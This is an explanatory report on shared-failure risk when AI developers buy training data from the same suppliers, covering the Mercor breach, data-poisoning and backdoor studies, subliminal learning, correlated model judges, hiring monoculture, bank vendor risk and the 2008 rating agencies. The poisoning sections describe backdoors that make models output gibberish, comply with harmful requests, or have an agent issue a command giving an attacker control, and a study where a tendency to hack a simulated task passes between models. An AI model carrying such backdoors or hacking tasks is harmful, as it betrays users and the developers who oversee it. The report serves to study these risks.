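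Someone who stole a supplier's files may also have been able to alter them. Stolen grading instructions would also show an attacker what reviewers look for, which would help them make altered records that pass review. Theft can also make a test unreliable without any tampering. For example, if the unpublished questions in Mercor's APEX benchmarks leaked into training data, models would score higher without being any better.

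### The Mercor breach

The attackers reached Mercor through shared software, a free library called LiteLLM that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* dates the start of the campaign to March 19, when the attackers compromised another tool, Trivy, and the attack on LiteLLM to March 24.

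The two malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. But programmers download the library millions of times a day. Two million downloads a day is about 55,000 every 40 minutes, though not all would have fetched a bad version.

Mercor confirmed the breach at the end of March, saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It was the first to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators.

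The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, the SANS Internet Storm Center reports. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gives a figure of only hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan reports that the gang published samples that seemed to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. There were also unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. When TechInformed published its article, Mercor had not confirmed that any data had left its systems.

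TechRepublic, citing WIRED, reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its current projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also reports an investigation at Anthropic. The breach may have exposed training methods, which the article describes as perhaps the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

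The lawsuits are about personal data. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Several contractors sued on April 1, and HR Dive counted at least four cases that month in the federal court for Northern California. The Wall Street Journal later counted at least seven class actions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Hausfeld, one of the law firms, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that it filed its complaint on April 21.

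Mercor strongly disputes what it calls the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits and said its investigation was continuing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by July.

There is no known report of anyone altering Mercor's training data. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who altered records would want to hide it, unlike a gang that steals data for ransom and has to announce the theft to get paid. The contractors who sued would have no way of finding out about the tampering, and a developer might not notice until its model misbehaved.

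The LiteLLM attackers tampered with a shared software supplier, and the altered component reached thousands of companies before anyone removed it. Altered data would probably spread less reliably, because malicious code can act as soon as a company runs it, while an altered record has to get past the buyer's filters and then have a lasting effect on the model.

### How little altered data is enough

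Most experiments on data poisoning study backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or other trigger appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on pretraining at the time, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish when the trigger appeared in the input, was harmless.

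One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Correct answers elsewhere in the training data can outweigh a supplier's honest errors. But clean data probably contains no examples of the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model learned from the altered documents. Buying from four suppliers therefore protects a developer less against tampering at one of them than against an honest error.

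Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns from example answers. For both Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of altered examples mattered much more than their share of the data. With Llama, this held even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning data is closer to what suppliers sell, and the researchers note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often produce it, though few people have studied how practical this would be.

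The figure of 250 may not apply directly to the models that companies sell. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The study also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

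Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives post-training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it altered, and then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was dangerous this time, because the trigger made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger and gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command:

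| Model size (parameters) | First kind of trigger | Second kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates look high because they count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works. A rate of 92.7% could reflect an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. But an attacker may need only one success, and a widely used agent would give them many chances.

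The amount of altered text was also large, at 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. However, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with an altered share of only 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

The backdoor became more effective as the models got bigger. This is worrying because the leading models are much larger, but three sizes are too few to tell whether the trend continues that far. On ordinary requests, the agents almost never produced the command. They also did about as well on standard tests as agents trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested only for ability would have missed the backdoor.

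Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is usually safe because developers curate it privately. This assumption fails if an attacker breaks into a supplier of that data and alters records. The altered records would enter training after pretraining, so less clean training would follow to weaken their effect.

### Altered preference ratings

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered preference ratings to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The results depended heavily on how the developer used the ratings.

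Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on ranked pairs of answers. Altering 2% of those pairs was enough to make a model with 1.7 billion parameters comply every time the trigger appeared. When a second model first learned from the ratings and then scored the main model's answers, altering 5% of the pairs had almost no effect. If two developers bought the same altered ratings, one could therefore end up with a compromised model while the other's was almost unaffected.

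Sanderson and colleagues then altered both the ratings and the example answers from an earlier stage. The combined attack worked with both methods, even with amounts of altered data that had failed at either stage alone. A supplier that sells both kinds of data to the same developer is therefore a concern, since one intruder might be able to alter both. It also means a developer can't safely judge each purchase separately.

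### Why tampering may not affect every customer

Developers filter and mix their data differently, so if a backdoor needs a minimum number of examples, the same altered dataset may affect one developer's model and not another's. Suppose a supplier sells the developers North and South a dataset with 300 altered documents, and that, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 are enough to create a backdoor and 100 are not. North uses the whole dataset, so its model has the backdoor. South uses a random third, which contains about 100 altered documents, so its model is unaffected.

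South might still have a problem if it rewrites each document in three forms. It would again have about 300 altered documents, unless the rewriting removed the trigger.

Later training can also remove a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. When Sanderson and colleagues altered only the example answers, clean preference training reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and it had hardly any effect on their backdoor. One possible explanation is that this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which the first backdoor had stopped them from doing. The second backdoor made an agent issue a command during ordinary work, which the preference data may never have covered. If so, later training protects developers mainly against the kinds of misbehaviour they already train against.

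An attacker whose trigger worked in only four of ten developers' models could still make four competing products fail on the same day. Comparing the models' mistakes on standard tests would not reveal the trigger beforehand, because the four models would share no unusual errors until someone used it.

### Hidden traits in data written by AI models

When a supplier uses an AI model to write its data, the model's defects can reach customers even without a hack. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen with no visible sign in the data. They made a "teacher" model favour a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to favour the same animal, an effect known as subliminal learning.

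Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both models started from the same weights. Their explanation is that training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait. If the two models started from the same weights, that movement also gives the student the trait, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. In a model that started from different weights, the same numbers would push the weights in a direction with no particular connection to the trait.

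*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a later paper by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), compared many pairs of small models and found that shared starting weights help a great deal in passing a preference from teacher to student but aren't strictly necessary. Among the students that showed a stronger preference than any of the control models, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points if the teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points if they had started from different weights and seen their pretraining data in a different order. There were exceptions, including an increase of 61 points between models that differed in both ways. In another family of models the two medians were closer, at 9.6 and 2.5 points.

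Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared when all of a model's weights were trained instead of using LoRA, which takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the wording around the questions. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same instructions as the training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions. The rate before training was 9%.

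Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They agree that training all the weights on a modest amount of data has little effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on. But with far more data, training all the weights also passed on the preference. Developers therefore can't assume they are safe just because they don't use LoRA.

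The risk from subliminal learning is probably greatest for small companies that fine-tune the same open model their supplier uses to generate data, because their models start from the same weights. If these companies buy the same ready-made datasets, the supplier's model could pass the same hidden trait to many of them. The leading developers pretrain their own models, so they are less likely to pick up a trait from a rival's model this way.

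A liking for owls would do little harm, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated task can also pass between models this way. The effect was sensitive to the exact setup, so the result shows that such transfer is possible but not how common it would be in normal training.

Suppliers mostly sell written answers rather than lists of numbers, and ordinary text can carry a preference between unrelated models more easily. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to it, but models from other families still picked up the preference. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and AI models could often identify by reading them. Different starting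 weights may therefore give little protection against a slant in a supplier's text, but a careful reviewer might notice it.

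## When simultaneous failure causes large-scale harm

Whether failures do more harm together than apart depends on how the harm adds up. Take ten models that each fail in 5% of cases, and compare failures that are independent with failures that always coincide:

| | Independent failures | Failures that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one model fails | 40% | 5% |
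| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10¹³ | 5% |

The fourth premise, that failing together is worse, is true only for some uses of AI. A borrower who needs a loan from just one of ten lenders is much worse off if the lenders' models wrongly reject the same people. Most research has looked at cases like this. But if ten shops' models wrongly refuse refunds, each refusal costs a customer the same whatever the other shops do, so the total harm depends only on the average failure rate. Failing together can even reduce harm. A thief who needs a password from just one of ten banks' models is less likely to get it if the models tend to fail together than if they fail independently at the same average rate.

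### Two firms and a better algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The two evaluators' mistakes are independent. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

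Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (These figures assume the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking model in the study. Each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely for a human evaluator and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm.) A firm's average gain is then:

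| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both use it and gain $123,600 each. They would have gained $124,100 each if both had used human evaluators. The firm that hires second bears the loss because it has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate ranking might have identified a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrated.

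Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. This can happen without faulty data or a sudden shock, which makes it hard to notice. But the loss in these examples is small, at about 0.5% here, about 4% in one of the study's own examples and about 0.2% in another with three firms. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans. Under some other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps.

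The loss also has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extend the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier study.) They prove that when each firm chooses its source selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choice of sources.

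The proof compares the result of firms choosing sources selfishly with the best possible result. Suppose the best choice of sources would lead to hires worth $1 million. If firms choosing selfishly have already hired people who account for at least half of that value, those hires alone are worth at least $500,000. Otherwise, people who account for more than half of the value are still available to firms that switch to the sources they would use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' current hires must already be worth at least that much.

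The guarantee assumes that no hire harms a firm, and that a ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Rankings with random errors usually meet the second condition, but rankings biased by purchased data might not. If a model learns from a supplier's records to rank good candidates from one region below weaker ones from elsewhere, the guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and with enough bias there is no limit on the loss.

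### Applicants in a larger market

These results are about employers' gains. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) also looks at applicants, in a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs. Every firm prefers the same strong applicants but sees only an imperfect score for each one. An applicant gets an offer from every firm where their score is above the cutoff, and accepts the offer they like best.

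Applicants get jobs they like better, on average, when all the firms share one score than when each firm has its own. With a shared score, an applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them and so gets their first choice, whereas with separate scores many applicants get only one or two offers and have to accept a firm they like less. The number of people without a job is the same either way, because the number of jobs is fixed.

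Sharing a score changes which applicants go without a job. A strong applicant who gets a separate score from each firm has many chances and will almost certainly score well enough to be hired somewhere, but one unlucky shared score shuts them out everywhere, and a weaker applicant with a lucky score gets a job instead. Firms that share a score therefore make worse hires, and Peng and Garg find that this effect is much larger with many firms than with two. With enough firms, those using separate scores hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each score is much less accurate than the shared one, provided that extreme scoring errors are rare.

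Kim and colleagues tested these predictions using résumés, job descriptions and 20 language models. In their interview simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview when employers used randomly chosen models. If all employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every employer would have interviewed the same top quarter.

They then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job to fill. As predicted, applicants who found jobs got closer to their first choice when every firm used the same model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when the firms' rankings were unrelated, but only about twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

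In a smaller version that used human ratings of how well applicants suited the jobs, firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the newest models from five companies. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but they were also more accurate, and in this market accuracy mattered more than diversity.

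The argument that sharing helps applicants depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A lender doesn't have a fixed number of loans to make, so when ten lenders wrongly refuse the same person, the money doesn't necessarily go to someone else. Peng and Garg say their results don't address the concern that a shared algorithm could spread racial or other bias. A bias in a supplier's records could shut out the same group in every market where firms use models trained on those records, whereas random errors shut out different people in different markets.

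### Models that check other models

Many companies use one AI model to check another, or ask several models and take the majority answer. These checks protect against a mistake only if the other models don't make it too. Suppose a shop uses a second model to review refund decisions, and both models learned from the same supplier's dataset, which wrongly counts the 30-day refund period from the order date. The second model will approve the first one's wrong refusals, and the shop will have more confidence in them than it would have had without the review.

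Even without a known common defect, panels of models add less protection than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, a formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

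effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k−1)ρ)

For this panel, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same average correlation would hardly help, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 94% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other datasets. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

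Some of this must be because certain pairs were hard or ambiguous. To account for that, the study grouped the pairs by how much human readers had disagreed about them. This explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. This measure of difficulty doesn't depend on the models' answers, so errors the models share don't make a pair count as harder. But a pair that is easy for people may still be hard for models for reasons unrelated to their training data.

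A test of legal knowledge gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. The models' average accuracy was 75%. A majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

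A company may still have reason to use several models. It can identify the best one only by marking a sample of answers itself, and a panel gives some protection against relying on a bad model. Diversity also helps when the models are about equally accurate. In one of Chen's experiments, combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

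A router sends each question to the model that seems most likely to get it right, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and moves to a better one if the first seems unsure. Chen points out that these systems, like voting, can't be right more often than 1 minus the joint failure rate. If every model is wrong, any answer the system picks is wrong. For the 67 models tested on mathematics, whose joint failure rate was 5.2%, the limit is therefore 94.8%.

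The best single model scored 83.6%, leaving up to 11 points to gain, but real systems may get little of that. In a separate test with 15 models, the best router captured only about 9% of the possible gain, and that result was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

The format of a test also affects how many joint failures it reveals. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that they all got wrong. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide joint failures, probably because at least one of many models will guess correctly.

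### Banks and their AI vendors

A bank can usually absorb a loss more easily when other banks are healthy, because it can sell loans to them or borrow from them. If many banks are in trouble at once, they all try to sell, prices fall, and the banks that lent to them lose money too.

Financial authorities have started to warn that AI could cause losses of this kind. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that relying on a few providers of AI models and infrastructure could create risk for the whole financial system (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reached similar conclusions. In May 2026 the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyberattacks, which reinforced existing expectations about how firms oversee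 outside suppliers and recover from attacks.

These warnings are mainly about companies that banks deal with directly, whereas a data supplier usually deals with the AI developer. A bank can list the AI services it pays for, but it may be unable to find out who supplied the data for the models behind them. Two banks that use different AI developers to avoid a common weakness could still depend on the same data supplier.

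*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attacker compromising an AI vendor that many banks use. The simulation has 60 vendors and 220 banks, 194 of which use the largest vendor. A compromise can spread between vendors that serve the same bank. It disrupts banks that use the affected vendors, and badly disrupted banks then pass losses to banks that have lent to them.

| Where the attack starts | Banks disrupted at the peak | Banks that fail | Average loss |
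|---|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical vendors | 128 | 8.1 | $1.6 trillion |
| A vendor of middling importance | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| A minor vendor | 12 | 0 | About zero |

Attacking ten minor vendors at once disrupted only about 27 banks and caused almost no loss, so the number of banks that depended on a vendor mattered more than the number of vendors attacked. Losses also grew when vendors took longer to repair the fault.

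The vendors and banks are all invented, and Leytes makes clear that the dollar figures are not a forecast. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a compromise spreads between vendors. A compromise that starts at one of the most critical vendors reaches an average of 43 of the 60. A faulty dataset would affect only the companies that train on it, but retraining the affected models could take longer than patching software.

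### What would turn a shared failure into a catastrophe

The Equifax error affected millions of people at once, but most of the harm was small and lenders could compensate for it, so it was not a catastrophe. A shared failure would be much more dangerous in models that choose drug doses or control a power grid, because people may not be able to undo the harm.

A simultaneous failure would also be more dangerous if nobody could stop it in time. People have less chance to step in and limit the damage when AI systems act autonomously, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards reduce failure rates but are still insufficient for many high-stakes uses, according to CADE Project's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

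Some failures develop slowly and are hard to detect. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that becomes less accurate as a lender takes on a new type of customer. The model still responds to every application on time and in the right format, so a system that monitors only for outages detects no problem. An error learned from purchased data would look much the same, except that the model would have been wrong from its first day in use.

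A fallback limits the harm only if it doesn't share the defect. Suppose a hospital's dosing model is wrong in 1% of cases, and a second model that checks it is wrong in 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05% of cases. If a tenth of the first model's errors come from purchased records that caused the same errors in the second, the figure rises to about 0.14%. If half do, it rises to about 0.5%, and the second model catches less than half of the first one's errors.

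Pharmacists who check doses themselves are a more independent fallback, as long as they still have the time and practice to do it. Shelby warns that a firm can build an important service around one outside model and never rehearse running the service without that model.

An accidental error in purchased data seems unlikely to meet all these conditions. It usually concerns a narrow subject, and the harm tends to build up case by case, which gives people time to complain. A planted trigger is more worrying because an attacker could choose the moment and the target. But experiments on data poisoning suggest that a trigger planted in the same dataset might work in some developers' models and not in others. A catastrophe would also require the affected models to control something critical.

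### The case for sharing

If a large supplier's data reduces every model's error rate, joint failures can become rarer even if the models' errors become more correlated. For two models with the same error rate p, the joint-failure formula becomes:

joint failure rate = p² + ρp(1−p)

Suppose that two developers make their own data. Each model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. Both are then wrong in 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 2.8% of cases. If the developers switch to the same supplier, the correlation will probably rise. The table shows how far each model's error rate would have to fall to keep the joint failure rate at 2.8%:

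| Correlation with shared data | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 2.8% |

If the correlation rises to 0.5, the supplier's data has to cut each model's errors by almost half just to keep joint failures as rare as before. A larger cut makes them rarer.

Gorbett and colleagues found a case where higher accuracy reduced joint failures without making errors less correlated. They compared asking a model directly whether a claim was true with using a probe on its internal activity. Two models both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time when asked directly and 9.1% of the time with probes, after the researchers adjusted the direct answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the direct answers, so almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy.

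When many models share data, they may all fail together more often even if each one is more accurate. Suppose ten developers can either make their own data, so that each model errs independently in 10% of cases, or share a supplier's data, so that all ten err together in 2% of cases. Over 100 cases, the separate models would make 100 errors in total on average, and the sharing models only 20. But all ten separate models would fail together only once in ten billion cases, compared with once in 50 for the sharing models. If every error does the same harm, sharing is five times better. Sharing is worse only if an error does more than five times as much harm when all the other models make it too. That could easily be true for a borrower who needs a loan from any one of ten lenders, but probably not for a customer who wants a refund from one shop.

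Sharing a supplier may also make a defect easier to find and repair. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault in their shared data in a given month, the chance that at least one notices is about 65%. The supplier can then correct the records once and tell all its customers, whereas ten separate faults would need ten investigations.

This works only if the developer who finds the fault reports it and the supplier passes the warning on. A shared defect also removes one of the easiest ways to find errors, which is to look for disagreement between models. Gorbett and colleagues found that, even without a known shared defect, disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Models that had learned a mistake from the same records would usually agree on it, so comparing them would not reveal it.

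## Credit-rating agencies and the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, banks, pension funds and insurers around the world relied on the same three companies to judge which mortgage investments were safe. All three rated thousands of these investments too highly, then downgraded them within months of each other. This is the best-known large-scale failure of a shared source of information, though much of what made it so destructive has no equivalent in the training data trade.

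### Ratings, mortgage securities and tranches

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The top grade is triple-A. The lowest "investment grade" rating is BBB, and anything below that is junk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, counted only six private-sector companies in the United States with a triple-A rating in early 2010.

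A mortgage security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. Suppose a bank pools loans worth $100 million and sells claims on them in three layers, called tranches: $5 million at the bottom, $15 million in the middle and $80 million at the top. The bottom tranche takes the first losses. If defaults cost the pool $12 million, the bottom tranche loses its full $5 million and the middle one loses $7 million. The top tranche loses nothing until losses exceed $20 million, so it can be much safer than the loans. Investors in the lower tranches get more interest in return for the risk. In a typical pool of risky mortgages, the agencies rated between 80% and 95% of the total triple-A.

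The middle tranches were hard to sell, so banks collected them from many pools into a new security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches as well. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, the agencies rated about 80% of these new tranches triple-A, even though most of the CDOs' assets were rated much lower.

### How three agencies came to judge most of the market

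In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. It accepted the ratings of the three dominant agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. The SEC never defined what made an agency acceptable, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes this approach as "we know it when we see it". Four more agencies gained the same status by 2000, but all four became part of Fitch.

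Other rules then made ratings more important. US money-market funds could hold only debt with high ratings. From 2001, American banks needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of triple-A mortgage securities, $8 if the rating was BBB and $16 if it was BB, one grade lower. They needed $4 for every $100 of home loans they held directly. A bank could therefore reduce the capital it needed by swapping its mortgages for triple-A securities made from other mortgages. Many pension and investment funds also wrote the agencies' ratings into their own rules.

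The bank selling a security paid the agency to rate it. Until the 1970s, investors had paid instead, by subscribing to the agencies' publications. A rating for a CDO typically cost between $250,000 and $500,000, and an agency that was too strict could lose the next deal to a competitor. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee said in a statement that the three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, and that most of the increase came from complex products like these.

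### Five loans that default together

Suppose a security fails only if all five of its loans default, and each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the security fails with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 times in 10 million. If the loans always default together, each loan is still only as risky as before, but the security fails 5% of the time, 160,000 times as often.

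As with the ten models that shared a supplier, even an unlikely common cause can make the estimated risk far too low. If there were a 1% chance that a fall in house prices would make every loan default, the security would fail about 32,000 times as often as the independent estimate predicts. Underestimating the risk of each loan causes a much smaller error. If the true chance of default were 10% and the defaults were independent, the security would fail only 32 times as often as predicted.

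CDOs were even more sensitive to this mistake than ordinary mortgage securities. A CDO worth $1.5 billion could be built from the $15 million middle tranches of 100 pools like the one above, with its top 80% rated triple-A. If the pools get into trouble independently, a few of the middle tranches may fail, and the bottom fifth of the CDO can absorb the loss. But if a national slump costs every pool $17 million, each middle tranche loses $12 million. The bottom fifth of the CDO is then worthless and its triple-A part loses three-quarters of its value, while the triple-A tranches of the original pools lose nothing.

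According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies believed that if one mortgage security went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. They expected good loans in one region to offset losses in another. But borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever risky mortgages were common, and the securities failed together.

### Twenty good years and unchecked loans

To estimate how often mortgage securities fail together, a rating agency needs records of many such failures, and there were hardly any. When Moody's revised its correlation estimates in 2005, it relied on about 20 years of history, during which house prices had mostly risen and riskier mortgages had been rare. The agencies had very little data on how those mortgages performed when prices were flat or falling.

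The huge number of loans in the records made this evidence look stronger than it was. A million loans made while house prices were rising are a good guide to how often people default after losing a job, but they contain no example of a national slump. Even if each year counts as a separate test, 20 years without a slump can't rule out an annual chance of about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

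The agencies also largely accepted the issuers' figures on borrowers and houses without checking the loan files. Many of those figures were unreliable. In 2005, 68% of one kind of adjustable mortgage from Countrywide and Washington Mutual, two large lenders, required little or no proof of the borrower's finances. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the firms packaging loans into securities checked samples of the loans, knew that a significant share did not meet the lenders' own standards, and sold the securities anyway without telling investors.

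Many of the people involved assumed someone else had done the checking. Michael Lamont, who had helped run the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told investigators it wasn't his job to decide whether the agencies' models had the right assumptions. Wing Chau, a CDO manager, relied on the agencies because their ratings had been so stable. Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that the agencies tended to agree, so the second rating added little protection.

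### Thousands of downgrades at once

In 2006 Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. A downgraded security does not necessarily default, but investors could learn very little from the rating about which securities would remain safe.

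The downgrades came in large batches. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate subcommittee, describes hundreds of downgrades within a few days in July 2007. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. One result, according to the report, was forced sales by the many investors who could not keep securities that lost their investment grade.

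Suppose a bank held $100 million of triple-A mortgage securities, for which the 2001 rule required $1.6 million of capital. If an agency cut the rating to BB, the requirement rose to $16 million, and the bank had to find another $14.4 million in the middle of a crisis or sell. A fund that could hold only investment-grade debt had to sell. Since everyone used the same ratings, they wanted to sell at the same time, and many of the usual buyers had the same rules and couldn't buy. Prices could therefore fall much further than the expected losses on the loans justified.

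Debt made this worse. Some investment funds that bought triple-A securities held almost $14 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, so a fall of just over 7% in asset values was enough to wipe out their capital. By one measure, some large investment banks had a ratio of 40 to 1, at which a fall of 2.5% would have the same effect. Firms in that position had to sell what they could, which lowered the value of other firms' assets.

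### Did the agencies cause the crisis?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. The Senate subcommittee called inaccurate triple-A ratings a key cause of the crisis. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* includes one agency's reply that it had misjudged the housing market, as many others had, but had not caused the crisis.

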